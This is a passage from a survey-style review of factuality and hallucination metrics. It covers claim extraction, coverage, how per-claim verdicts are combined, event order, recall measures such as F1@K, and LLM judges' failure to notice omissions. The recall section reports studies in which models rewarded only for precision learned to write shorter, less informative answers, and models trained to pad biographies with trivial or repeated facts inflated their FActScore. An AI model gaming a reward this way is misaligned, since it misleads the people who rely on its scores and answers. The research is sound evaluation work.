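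Shared names cause this kind of confusion. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The response was about a Swedish footballer, but evidence about another Ann Jansson could make the claim look true. They tested 726 claims from biographies of people who share names, and counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on the right person's page:

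| Form of the claim | Accuracy on supported claims | Accuracy on unsupported claims | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original atomic claim | 77.5% | 22.4% | 68.7% |
| Rewritten with SAFE's prompt | 81.3% | 31.9% | 73.4% |
| Rewritten to identify the person | 81.5% | 38.8% | 74.7% |
| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 84.3% | 33.6% | 76.2% |

Adding context helped in every case, though the checker still missed most unsupported claims. The simple prompt had the highest overall accuracy, partly because most of the claims were supported. If supported and unsupported claims counted equally, Gunjal and Durrett's method, which adds just enough context to identify the person, would rank first.

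Adding too much context can make a claim harder to support. If a program rewrites "The album was released in 2018" to say that it was a compilation album, evidence that confirms only the date no longer supports the whole claim. An editor might then change the date even though it is correct. In a test with artificial evidence, Gunjal and Durrett found unnecessary additions of this kind in 1.7% of claims rewritten with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% of those rewritten with the simple prompt.

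*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the checker both the short and the longer version of each claim. The short version specifies what to check, and the longer one explains what it means. In one example, a program added the wrong real name to a claim that the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera had begun his career. The longer version failed, but the checker accepted the short one when given both.

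Context had a large effect on scores. The same biographies averaged 33.0% when the checker saw only short claims, 46.0% when it saw rewritten ones, and between 41.5% and 61.5% when it saw short claims with various kinds of context. Many verdicts changed just because a name replaced "she" or "he". The researchers did not compare the verdicts with human labels, so it is unclear which version was most accurate. A checker might also accept a false claim more readily after reading a fluent sentence that repeats it.

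### Many small verdicts, one large one

Even perfect splitting leaves the problem of combining the verdicts. Suppose a response contains n supported claims, and the checker wrongly flags each with probability f. If its errors are independent, it passes one claim with probability 1 − f and all n with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Under a rule that fails the response if any claim fails:

probability of wrongly flagging a sound response = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

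| Claims | False alarms when f = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 7 | 30% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 58 | 95% |

To keep false alarms at 5% for a response with 20 claims, the checker could wrongly flag only about one supported claim in 390.

The same rule does catch most bad responses. Suppose one of the 20 claims is false and the checker has an 80% chance of catching it. The rule will flag the response 92% of the time, often because of a false alarm on another claim. But it passes only 36% of sound responses, so its balanced accuracy is 64%, compared with 87.5% for the checker on individual claims.

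Requiring two failed claims instead of one reduces false alarms from 64% to 26%. But it also reduces the chance of flagging the response with one false claim from 92% to 55%, and balanced accuracy stays at 64%. Raising the score needed to flag a claim similarly lowers f but lets more false claims through.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a source is badly written, the checker may misjudge many claims about it. If it wrongly flags half the supported claims in one response out of ten, and none in the others, its average error rate is still 5%, but it wrongly flags only about 10% of sound responses with 20 claims. The formula that assumes independence can therefore greatly overstate the share of sound responses that are wrongly flagged. It would understate that share in the unusual case where errors occur together less often than chance predicts.

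Averaging reduces the effect of one false alarm but, as with SummaC, can hide a real error. Even the harmonic mean that Hu, Long and Wang used can hide one. If 19 claims score 0.99 and one scores 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.51, which just passes their threshold. If the low score were 0.01, the mean would be 0.17 and the response would fail. The verdict then depends on the difference between 0.05 and 0.01, although both scores mean "almost certainly unsupported".

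A checker with a 5% false-alarm rate will give sound responses a precision of 95% on average, whether they contain seven claims or seventy. The errors build up only when a developer combines the verdicts on individual claims into a single pass or fail.

### Agreement across metrics

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a broader study that tested whether metrics work outside the tasks their developers built them for. It examined six families of metric, which were based on word overlap, similarity of meaning, consistency according to the trained evaluator UniEval, answers to generated questions (Q²), entailment in dialogue (Critic), and the verdict of a GPT-4 judge. It also combined five of the metrics into an ensemble.

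They used two collections of conversations based on source texts, FaithDial and Begin, along with TruthfulQA and HaluEval. Begin and HaluEval, which had human labels, supplied five test sets:

| Metric | Average agreement | Range across five sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge | 0.74 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Ensemble | 0.72 | 0.42–0.96 |
| Q² | 0.68 | 0.54–0.82 |
| Critic | 0.67 | 0.49–0.83 |
| Similarity to the source (K-BERTScore) | 0.65 | 0.43–0.83 |
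| UniEval consistency | 0.50 | 0.36–0.65 |

The GPT-4 judge was the most dependable, but the comparison is rough because Kulkarni and colleagues used different measures. They used weighted F1 for GPT-4 and Critic, which give yes-or-no labels, and the area under a precision-recall curve for the other metrics. The metrics also correlated weakly with one another. On two datasets, UniEval and K-BERTScore appeared to agree because both labelled every response a hallucination, and most of the responses were hallucinations.

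For TruthfulQA and FaithDial, the researchers generated responses with 37 models, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Scores from the GPT-4 judge improved with model size, but other metrics showed no steady trend, and K-BERTScore results sometimes got worse. Some of the disagreement arose because Gemma models declined to answer. Critic and GPT-4 scored these refusals favourably, while K-BERTScore scored them poorly because they had little in common with the source.

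These results support using a capable judge but provide little evidence about splitting. The study included no metric like FActScore. Q² comes closest, because it turns parts of a response into questions, but it also used much weaker models than GPT-4. Its lower average could be due to the models, the questions or the different scoring measure.

### A comparison with the same checker

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, kept the checker constant and varied the evidence. They took 399 complicated rumours from Twitter, split them into 1,169 smaller claims, and had people label each one and mark the sentences that settled it. Qwen3-14B, an open model, then judged whether each rumour was true or false. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 for true and false rumours, depended heavily on what the model received:

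| Input in addition to the rumour | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, with no splitting | 56.4% |
| Claims with human labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 58.7% |
| Claims with human labels and matching evidence | 62.7% |
| Claims with matching evidence but no labels | 54.9% |
| Claims with Qwen's own labels and matching evidence | 59.6% |
| Claims with Qwen's own labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 43.4% |

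Splitting a response into claims improved accuracy most clearly when people had first found the right sentences and labelled the claims, which is most of the work an automatic metric is meant to do. When Qwen labelled the claims and was given all the evidence, splitting made the verdict much less accurate. On two other datasets, the model received unlabelled claims and repeated evidence. Macro-F1 fell from 75.5% to 68.8% on one and barely changed on the other.

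This suggests that finding the right evidence for each claim matters more than splitting itself. But the test used rumours rather than model responses, and Qwen received all the claims in one prompt instead of checking them separately. ElementCheck (2026) also includes a matched comparison, but that comparison is more relevant to cost.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would start with responses ranging from a short paragraph to a long report, each with a complete source text. People would mark every hallucinated passage before any program split the response. This order would avoid the bias in RefChecker's comparison, where the human labels covered only what the extractor had found.

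The same checker would then assess each response in several forms: whole, by sentence, as claims alone, and as claims alongside the full response. It would receive the same source each time, so that better retrieval could not be mistaken for better checking. The researchers should repeat the test with a small entailment model and with one of the strongest judges of 2026, because the older results suggest that weak checkers benefit most from splitting.

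Two further conditions would separate the effect of splitting from other possible advantages. In one, the judge would check the whole response sentence by sentence in a single call, as the FACTS judges do. In the other, it would assess the whole response as many times as there are claims, and the majority verdict would be used. If these repeated assessments were as accurate as checking each claim separately, the benefit would come from extra computation.

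The researchers would use a separate set of responses to set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of sound responses. They would then compare how many hallucinated responses each method catches at each length. They would also compare how often each method flags the passage that people had marked, because a method can correctly reject a response while flagging the wrong claim.

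## Which claims in a response go unchecked?

An extractor that overlooks the two staffing claims in the Harbour Clinic response raises its precision from 4 ÷ 7 to 4 ÷ 5, as the first section showed. Extractors also leave content out on purpose. Many discard sentences that look unverifiable, and some discard sentences that could mean more than one thing. An extractor can also keep every separate fact and still lose the relation between them, such as the "because" that links the patient numbers to the doubled staff. Each kind of omission has a different effect on the clinic response:

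| What the extractor does | Claims checked | Precision | Claim coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 7 | 57% | 100% |
| Overlooks both staffing claims | 5 | 80% | 71% |
| Loses only the "because" | 6 | 67% | 86% |
| Discards the second sentence | 3 | 67% | 43% |

The last two rows have the same precision, although one extractor checked twice as many claims as the other. Omissions raise the score here because they remove hallucinations. If the extractor had instead omitted the beds and the patient count, which are both correct, precision would have dropped to 40%. A metric that checks a random sample of claims can estimate precision without bias, but extractors don't omit claims at random.

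Some systems limit the number of claims in advance. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a checker that extracts at most four claims per sentence and ten per response. The limit would be eight for the clinic response, which is enough, but only ten for a forty-sentence report. Because a language model may correct an error while copying it out, the checker's prompt also tells the model to reproduce each claim exactly, even if it looks wrong.

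### How Claimify chooses claims

Metropolitansky and Larson built an extractor called Claimify, which works through a response one sentence at a time.

In the selection stage, a language model takes a sentence and up to five sentences on either side as input, and determines whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. The model drops advice and speculation, and trims sentences that are only partly verifiable. For example, it removes "mind blowing" from a sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, but keeps the number. Some cuts are more debatable, such as when the model shortened a sentence about organisms threatened by logging and mining by removing the statement that they might not survive much longer without conservation. A reader might well want to check that statement.

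Claimify's disambiguation stage checks for unclear references and for grammar that allows more than one reading. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. The model determines whether a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, given the question and the preceding sentences. If they would, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. If not, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

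Claimify discarded a sentence that credited Niels Bohr, Erwin Schrödinger, Wolfgang Pauli, Linus Pauling and others with developing quantum mechanics and electron shell theory, without specifying who worked on which. If the list had included someone who worked on neither, Claimify would have discarded that error too. The clinic response is similarly ambiguous, because "because she doubled the staff" might explain the 40 beds as well as the 9,200 patients. Most readers would probably apply it only to the patients, but a model that classified the sentence as ambiguous would discard four claims, two of them hallucinations.

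The decomposition stage splits the remaining sentences into claims that make sense on their own. Claimify puts inferred context in square brackets, so a reader can see which words it added.

### Sentence coverage and element coverage

Researchers need a list of the claims an extractor should have found to measure how many it misses. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing answers about scholarly papers to their evidence, reports that no gold-standard dataset lists every atomic claim in its texts. Metropolitansky and Larson approached the problem in two ways, using BingCheck, a collection of 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot.

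Three annotators, one of them an author of the paper, labelled 6,490 sentences according to whether they contained a factual claim. These labels can be used to test *sentence-level coverage*, meaning whether the extractor produced at least one claim from each sentence that contains one.

This test counts a useless claim as much as a good one. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes." One extractor produces the claims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes. Another produces the claims that it has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. Both lists pass at the sentence level, but only the second would let a checker catch a wrong number.

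*Element-level coverage* distinguishes between them. A language model first breaks the sentence into pieces of information, or elements, and labels each as verifiable or unverifiable. Here the 50 stars and the 13 stripes are verifiable, and "iconic" is not. A second prompt then checks which elements the extracted claims cover. The extractor that gave the numbers covers both of them and correctly leaves out "iconic", while the other covers neither number and includes "iconic".

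Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with the extraction steps of VeriScore, SAFE and DnDScore (DnD for short), running all four on GPT-4o:

| Extractor | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements left out | Claims that follow from the text | Claims extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% | 89.1% | 29,036 |
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% | 99.0% | 12,533 |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% | 96.6% | 24,185 |
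| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 7,475 |

DnD covered more of the verifiable content than the other methods by extracting nearly everything. It included about four fifths of the unverifiable elements, and one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text. VeriScore included almost nothing unverifiable but left 44% of the verifiable content unchecked. Claimify covered as much as SAFE with about half as many claims.

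These figures change the meaning of Song and colleagues' earlier finding that people preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of judgements. The annotators had to weigh missing facts against unverifiable claims, and they probably preferred a short, clean list to a long, messy one even when the short list omitted many facts.

The extractors' ranking also depends on the summary statistic. VeriScore ranks last on F1, at 71.5%, because F1 doesn't count correct omissions of unverifiable content. Averaging the first two columns of the table puts it second at 76.5%, well ahead of SAFE and DnD. F1 is probably the better guide for someone checking medical advice, because missing a wrong dose is much worse than searching needlessly for evidence about an opinion.

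Measuring coverage by sentence misses most of SAFE's omissions. SAFE produced a claim from 99.5% of the sentences that contained one, but its claims covered only 87.4% of the verifiable elements. Coverage may be lower in normal use, because the test appears to include only SAFE's splitting and rewriting steps, not its relevance check, which can discard good claims.

Coverage also depends on which model extracts the claims. Using a different measure, Wang and colleagues found that VeriScore's average sentence coverage ranged from 56% with GPT-5.1 to 88% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

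### What the coverage test leaves out

Claimify had one advantage in this comparison, because Metropolitansky and Larson removed the sentences it had discarded as ambiguous instead of counting them as missed. They also removed invalid sentences, such as fragments and bare references. The two groups made up 9% of all sentences and the invalid ones alone made up 8%, so only about 1% were removed as ambiguous. Counting all the ambiguous sentences as missed claims would lower Claimify's sentence-level coverage from 93.9% to roughly 92%. Discarding whole sentences therefore did little harm on BingCheck, though it might do more on legal or historical texts with long, complicated sentences.

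The element-level test also covered only the 81% of sentences where the model's labels matched the human labels on whether there was anything to verify. The sentences where the labels differed may well have been harder for the extractors too.

Metropolitansky and Larson checked 806 of the coverage labels by hand and disagreed with 25, of which 24 counted content as covered when it was not. In one case, an answer stated that gene therapy aims to treat genetic diseases by delivering corrected genes to the affected cells. The extracted claims mentioned the aim, the corrected genes and the cells but did not connect them, and the model still labelled the statement as fully covered.

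The lists of elements used as the answer key had a similar weakness. One sentence described how Google's policy of letting employees spend 20% of their time on their own projects had led to Gmail, Google News and Google Maps. The elements included the policy and the three products but not the causal link between them, so an extractor that also omitted the link could get full marks.

### Claims that lose their context

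A claim can be on the list while the statement it came from goes unchecked, as when evidence about a different Ann Jansson makes a claim about the footballer look true. Metropolitansky and Larson ran their test for missing context, which compares the verdicts on a claim with and without its full context, on all four extractors. With evidence from Google, the results were:

| Extractor | No problem | Same verdict, wrong evidence | Different verdict |
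|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 80.6% | 7.9% | 11.5% |
| DnD | 78.4% | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| VeriScore | 78.3% | 9.8% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 78.2% | 9.2% | 12.5% |

"Wrong evidence" here means that both versions passed but the evidence for the shorter one did not support the longer one, as in the Ann Jansson example. Claimify did best, but its lead of about two points is much smaller than the differences in coverage. For every extractor, adding context changed the verdict on roughly one claim in eight. Some of those changes may only reflect chance differences between the two searches.

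### A much better result from 410 claims

More recent evidence suggests that a good model can extract nearly everything. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 responses. They found 409 (99.8%) faithful to the response, although 13 could not be understood without more context.

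The 99.8% figure measures the accuracy of the extracted claims and doesn't account for missing ones. The researchers checked separately for omissions and found three, so the extractor captured 410 of 413 claims, or about 99.3%.

If omissions occurred independently, three omissions in 413 would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 2.1%. Even the upper figure is far below the 12% of verifiable elements that Claimify missed. But claims from one response are not independent, and 15 responses are too few to rule out an occasional serious failure. If an extractor lost a whole paragraph in one response out of ten, a sample of 15 would still have a 21% chance of containing no such failure.

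The texts were also relatively easy because they were factual accounts of people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, with few arguments or recommendations to separate from the facts. The check came before the step that removes subjective claims, so the 99.3% doesn't account for any verifiable claims that step discarded. And the two researchers started from a finished list, which can make its omissions easy to miss. Their result is good evidence that a capable model rarely misses facts in plain encyclopedic prose, but weak evidence about other kinds of writing.

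Selecting claims from long documents can be much harder. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (November 2026) tested ten models on full company filings in which people had marked the relevant claims. No model's precision reached 18%, and the best F1, from Claude Haiku 4.5, was 27.6%. The models were much better at categorizing claims that had already been selected. These scores are not comparable with Claimify's, because the task was to find particular claims rather than list them all. But metrics that check only the "key" claims in a research report have to make a similar selection.

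### Recovering lost conditions and causes

In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied omissions that element-level coverage tends to miss. Four annotators examined 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They judged 12.7% of the facts incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. For instance, one answer said the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the fact SAFE extracted left out the condition. The annotators also found that the extracted facts missed an average of 1.24 relations of time or cause per response.

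VeriFact adds a repair step to SAFE's extraction. A program first finds stretches of the response whose words appear in none of the extracted facts. In the clinic response, "because" could be one. Three language models then judge whether these stretches contain a missing relation and whether any extracted fact is incomplete. If any of the three flags a problem, a language model completes the fact or adds the missing one. One flag is enough because a false alarm should at worst cause an unnecessary rewrite. Together, the three models caught 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing facts that people had identified.

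Liu and colleagues tested VeriFact on responses that they had chosen because SAFE's extraction had many such problems:

| Extractor | Incomplete facts | Missing facts per response | Human-written facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.4% | 0.86 | 60.0% |
| SAFE | 56.7% | 1.22 | 77.5% |
| VERIFY | 43.4% | 0.51 | 78.7% |
| VeriFact | 22.5% | 0.76 | 87.1% |

VERIFY, another claim-level metric, lost the fewest relations because it extracts fewer, longer facts. This further supports using larger units, although a longer fact makes an error harder to locate.

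GPT-4o measured all three quantities and was also one of VeriFact's three judges, which could have favoured VeriFact. Any bias is probably small, because a version that used only the open model Qwen 2.5 32B as judge still covered 85.4% of the human-written facts. The annotators made their lists by correcting SAFE's, which is a more serious limitation because any fact that both SAFE and the annotators overlooked would be missing from those lists.

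After people filled in the missing conditions, 24.9% of the incomplete facts received a different label. The number of supported facts fell sharply and the number of contradicted ones rose, so the omissions had made the responses look more accurate than they were.

### True facts in a false order

A response can mislead even if every fact in it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such cases. In its main example, Amy leaves her violent partner, Mike, and later goes out with John. A false version moves the outing with John before the violence, so Amy appears to have provoked it. Each event did happen, so a metric that checks them one at a time finds no error.

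The benchmark has 1,303 sets of texts based on television transcripts and books. For each set, GPT-4o-mini divided a correct summary into events, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a false summary by adding one event at a time, with instructions to treat each as happening after the last. The easiest false summaries reverse the order of 80–90% of pairs of events, and the hardest reverse 5–15%. In a human check of 200 false summaries, at least 96% at every level of difficulty differed in meaning from the original, and at least 98% kept the events intact.

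Zheng and colleagues measured how well each metric separated the correct summaries from the lies, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Metric | Unit checked | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic facts | 0.505 |
| SummaC, simpler version | Sentences | 0.516 |
| SummaC-Conv | Sentences | 0.559 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 0.566 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | Whole summary | 0.642 |
| DoveScore | Facts and their order | 0.653 |

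FActScore did no better than chance. The GPT-4o-mini judge did better, and since FActScore used the same model, the judge's advantage came from reading the summary whole. But the judge was still poor, scoring only 0.586 on the hardest lies. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the best judges of 2026 would probably do better. FActScore is unlikely to benefit as much from a stronger model, because most of the information about order is lost before the checking begins.

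DoveScore, the researchers' own metric, keeps that information. It separates events from descriptions and checks each against the source. It then puts the correct events into two lists, one in the order the source gives and one in the order the response gives:

order score = 1 − (pairs of events in reversed order ÷ all pairs of events)

The final score is:

DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

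where α is the share of extracted facts that are events. Take the false sentence from an earlier section, "Dr Lena Ortiz took charge in 2019, and then the clinic opened." It contains two events and no descriptions, so α is 1. Both events are supported, which would give a perfect FActScore. But the only pair is in the wrong order, so the order score is 0 and so is the DoveScore.

This raised the average AUROC to slightly above the whole-text judge's, while still showing which events failed. But checking order only partly substitutes for checking causes. It would not help with the clinic's "because", since Ortiz could have doubled the staff before the clinic treated those patients without causing the number.

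### What a metric should publish

*DecMetrics* (2025) includes completeness among the properties that researchers should measure when a program splits a text into claims. If a metric reports its coverage as well as its precision, a reader can work out how much the unchecked claims might matter:

lowest possible precision = coverage × reported precision

highest possible precision = coverage × reported precision + (1 − coverage)

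When the extractor misses the two staffing claims in the clinic response, coverage is 5 ÷ 7 and reported precision is 80%. If the reported verdicts are correct, precision over all seven claims must be between 57%, if both missed claims are unsupported, and 86%, if both are supported.

The same calculation shows roughly what the BingCheck results imply. If VeriScore reported 90% precision with 56.1% coverage, the true precision could be between 50% and 94%. With Claimify's coverage of 87.6%, the range would be 79% to 91%.

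Wang and colleagues multiply coverage by balanced accuracy, so a metric can't get a high score by checking only easy sentences. The two numbers should still appear separately, because a metric with 90% coverage and 60% accuracy gets the same product as one with 60% coverage and 90% accuracy. The first makes many wrong judgements, while the second leaves much of the text unchecked.

Developers should also report the extraction model, the type of text and the rule for counting claims with any coverage figure, since all three can change it. They should publish the share of unverifiable content that the extractor correctly leaves out, because an extractor can reach high coverage by keeping everything. They should test relations separately, with responses that contain known errors of cause, condition, negation and order.

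For an individual response, the most useful addition would be a copy of the text with each unchecked passage highlighted and the reason it was skipped: unverifiable, ambiguous, or over the limit on claims. An editor could then see that the sentence about the doubled staff had no verdict and check it by hand.

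## Do the metrics notice what a response leaves out?

Claim coverage measures how much of a response the metric checks. A metric can check every claim in a response and still give it a perfect score when it omits most of what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks for a description of Harbour Clinic and the model replies, "It opened in 2011." The reply makes one claim and the source supports it, so precision and claim coverage are both 100%.

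Source recall exposes the gap:

source recall = relevant source facts stated correctly ÷ all relevant source facts

The source contains five facts: the clinic opened in 2011, it has 40 beds, Ortiz runs it, she has done so since 2019, and it treated 9,200 patients in 2023. The original response gets all of them right except the 2019 date. F1 here combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R), which is low if either one is low:

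| Response | Precision | Source recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original response | 4/7 (57%) | 4/5 (80%) | 67% |
| "It opened in 2011." | 1/1 (100%) | 1/5 (20%) | 33% |

Precision favours the short reply, and F1 favours the original despite its three hallucinations.

The choice matters even more when developers use a metric to train a model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model rewarded only for precision learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers. An error-free answer with one fact gets the same precision as an error-free answer with fifty, and is much easier to produce. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, likewise report that training with FActScore as the reward consistently sacrificed recall for precision.

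### Counting facts with F1@K

Source recall needs a list of relevant facts, and most questions don't come with one. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, call it practically impossible to identify a definite set of facts that a response should include. SAFE therefore uses a count. Its developers choose a number K, and a response with at least K supported facts gets full recall:

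recall at K = min(S ÷ K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × (recall at K) ÷ (P + recall at K)

S is the number of supported facts and P is precision. If S is 0, so is the score.

With K set to 5, the original clinic response has a recall of 4 ÷ 5 and a precision of 4 ÷ 7, so its F1@5 is 67%. This matches the F1 above because its four supported claims happen to be four of the five source facts. Other values of K give very different results:

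| K | Original response | "It opened in 2011." |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 100% |
| 2 | 73% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 33% |
| 32 | 21% | 6% |

Researchers don't agree on how to choose K. Song and colleagues used the median number of claims that the tested models made in each domain, which ranged from 11 for everyday chatbot conversations to 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. Under that rule, adding a few wordy models to a comparison can lower another model's score even if its answers don't change. *FactAlign* (2024) set K at 100 and told models to give as many details as possible. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), Jafari, Allan and Iyyer object that the right number depends on the question and the level of detail the user wants, neither of which can be inferred from what models usually write.

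Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs and can penalise concise answers. In their tests, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 8.6 sentences per response and scored 43.5, while an earlier version averaged 16 sentences and scored 56.0. They attribute the lower score to the shorter responses.

F1@K also does not account for which facts a response contains. A response could say that Harbour Clinic exists, has beds, treats patients, has somebody in charge and was open in 2023. The source supports all five claims, so F1@5 is 100%, even though the response gives none of the five facts listed above.

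Chen and colleagues saw a similar problem in early training experiments. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, its answer described him as an immigration attorney, stated that few details were available, and gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward therefore combined precision with the number of correct facts and an LLM's judgement of whether the answer was better than a reference answer. Across six test sets, the trained model's precision rose by 23.1 points on average, and its answers contained 23% more correct facts.

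### Repeated and trivial claims

Padding can also raise precision. If the original clinic response restated the opening year in three more ways, and the metric counted each restatement as a separate claim, precision would rise from 4 ÷ 7 to 7 ÷ 10.

To see how far this could go, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained two models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. They scored the results with FActScore, first alone and then with Core, their method for filtering claims:

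| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 is a far weaker model from 2019, but its uninformative biographies outscored Mistral's ordinary ones by 28 points.

Core works between splitting and checking. It starts with statements that would be true of almost any subject, such as that the person exists or is famous. A model then estimates the probability of each claim given each of these statements, and the claim's weight is:

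weight = the smallest value of −ln(probability)

"Harbour Clinic is a clinic", with a probability of 0.99, has a weight of 0.01, while "Harbour Clinic has 40 beds", with a probability of 0.02, has a weight of 3.9. Core then selects the claims with the highest total weight, but no selected claim may entail another, so it keeps only one of several paraphrases. A fixed share of the claims must also follow from the text they came from. The metric checks only the selected claims.

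Core's rule against entailment can discard correct claims. "Dr Lena Ortiz has led Harbour Clinic since 2016" entails that she runs the clinic, so Core can keep only one of those claims. It would probably keep the more specific one, which is false, and the response would lose credit for naming the right person. When Jiang and colleagues combined Core with SAFE, the score of ordinary medical answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Some of the discarded claims may have been padding, but others may have been correct and useful.

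Core does nothing about omissions. "It opened in 2011" is informative and unrepeated, so its precision is still 100%.

### A test with a list of the relevant facts

Researchers can measure recall directly in Formula 1 racing because public timing data record when each driver stopped, which tyres they used and where they finished. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) used fixed rules to list the relevant facts for 7,253 decisions in 157 races. For an undercut, in which a driver tries to pass a rival by stopping for new tyres first, the list contains both drivers' pit laps, the move and its outcome, and the time gained.

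Models received the data and explained the decisions in English, Spanish or Portuguese. An LLM extracted their claims, and a program compared the claims with the data. The model comparisons used a sample of 207 decisions:

| Model | English: precision | English: recall | English: F1 | Portuguese: precision | Portuguese: recall | Portuguese: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
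| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

The paper's main example is grok-4.3. In Portuguese, it narrowly had both the highest precision (0.001 above GPT-5.5) and the lowest F1 (0.009 below Gemini). In English, it had the highest F1 among the models that Santillana had not fine-tuned for the task. It made about nine claims per explanation in English and four in Portuguese.

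Precision and F1 rank the models differently in every language, as Santillana reports, but the size of the change varies. In English, Claude and grok-4.3 only swap first and second place, while in Spanish Claude has the lowest precision of the six models and the highest F1. The English figures for grok-4.3 and DeepSeek are based on fewer cases because a content filter blocked about a third of the prompts.

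Santillana tested an English prompt that asked five models for every fact the data supported. The models stated fewer of the facts on average, with recall falling from 0.60 to 0.47. Only Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini improved, and grok-4.3's recall dropped from 0.84 to 0.27.

Santillana concludes that the original prompt did not cause the omissions. But it is odd for a model to state so many fewer facts when asked for all of them, and the scoring may have contributed to the drop. Santillana warns that failed claim extractions can count as zeros, and reports that this reversed a ranking until the responses were rescored. The test also left out Portuguese, the language in which grok-4.3 had omitted the most.

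The second test used US weather forecasts, with 150 records per language. Each record listed the temperature, wind, chance of precipitation and sky conditions. In English, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of five models, at 0.945, but a recall of only 0.51. DeepSeek had the lowest precision, 0.864, but its recall of 0.85 gave it by far the highest F1. But in Portuguese it had both the lowest precision and the lowest F1, so lower precision didn't always come with better coverage.

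Even the Formula 1 lists are complete only for the kinds of fact that the rules derive. In one case, a model named Verstappen as a driver's teammate and described an effect on the title race. Neither claim was in the data, but the extractor had no category for such claims, so the response still got perfect precision.

### Can a judge find a missing fact?

An LLM judge that reads the source and the whole response could in principle find omissions without a list. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pairs of medical consultation notes built to differ by one error. In 293 pairs the flawed note left out a fact from the transcript, and in 202 it added or altered something.

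The researchers tried eight versions of a judge, varying whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a score or a yes-or-no answer, and how many times they ran it. They measured how often the judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, counting ties as half. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, and from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.63 for omissions.

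The judges did better when they had something specific to look for. One method listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each appeared in the note. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt that told the judge to follow the same procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct ones. Both methods still missed most of the omissions. The eight basic judges answered without reasoning first, so the best judges of 2026 might do better with more computation. But *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) also found that LLM judges could barely distinguish complete from incomplete medical answers, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56 on one dataset.

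### Is an omission a hallucination?

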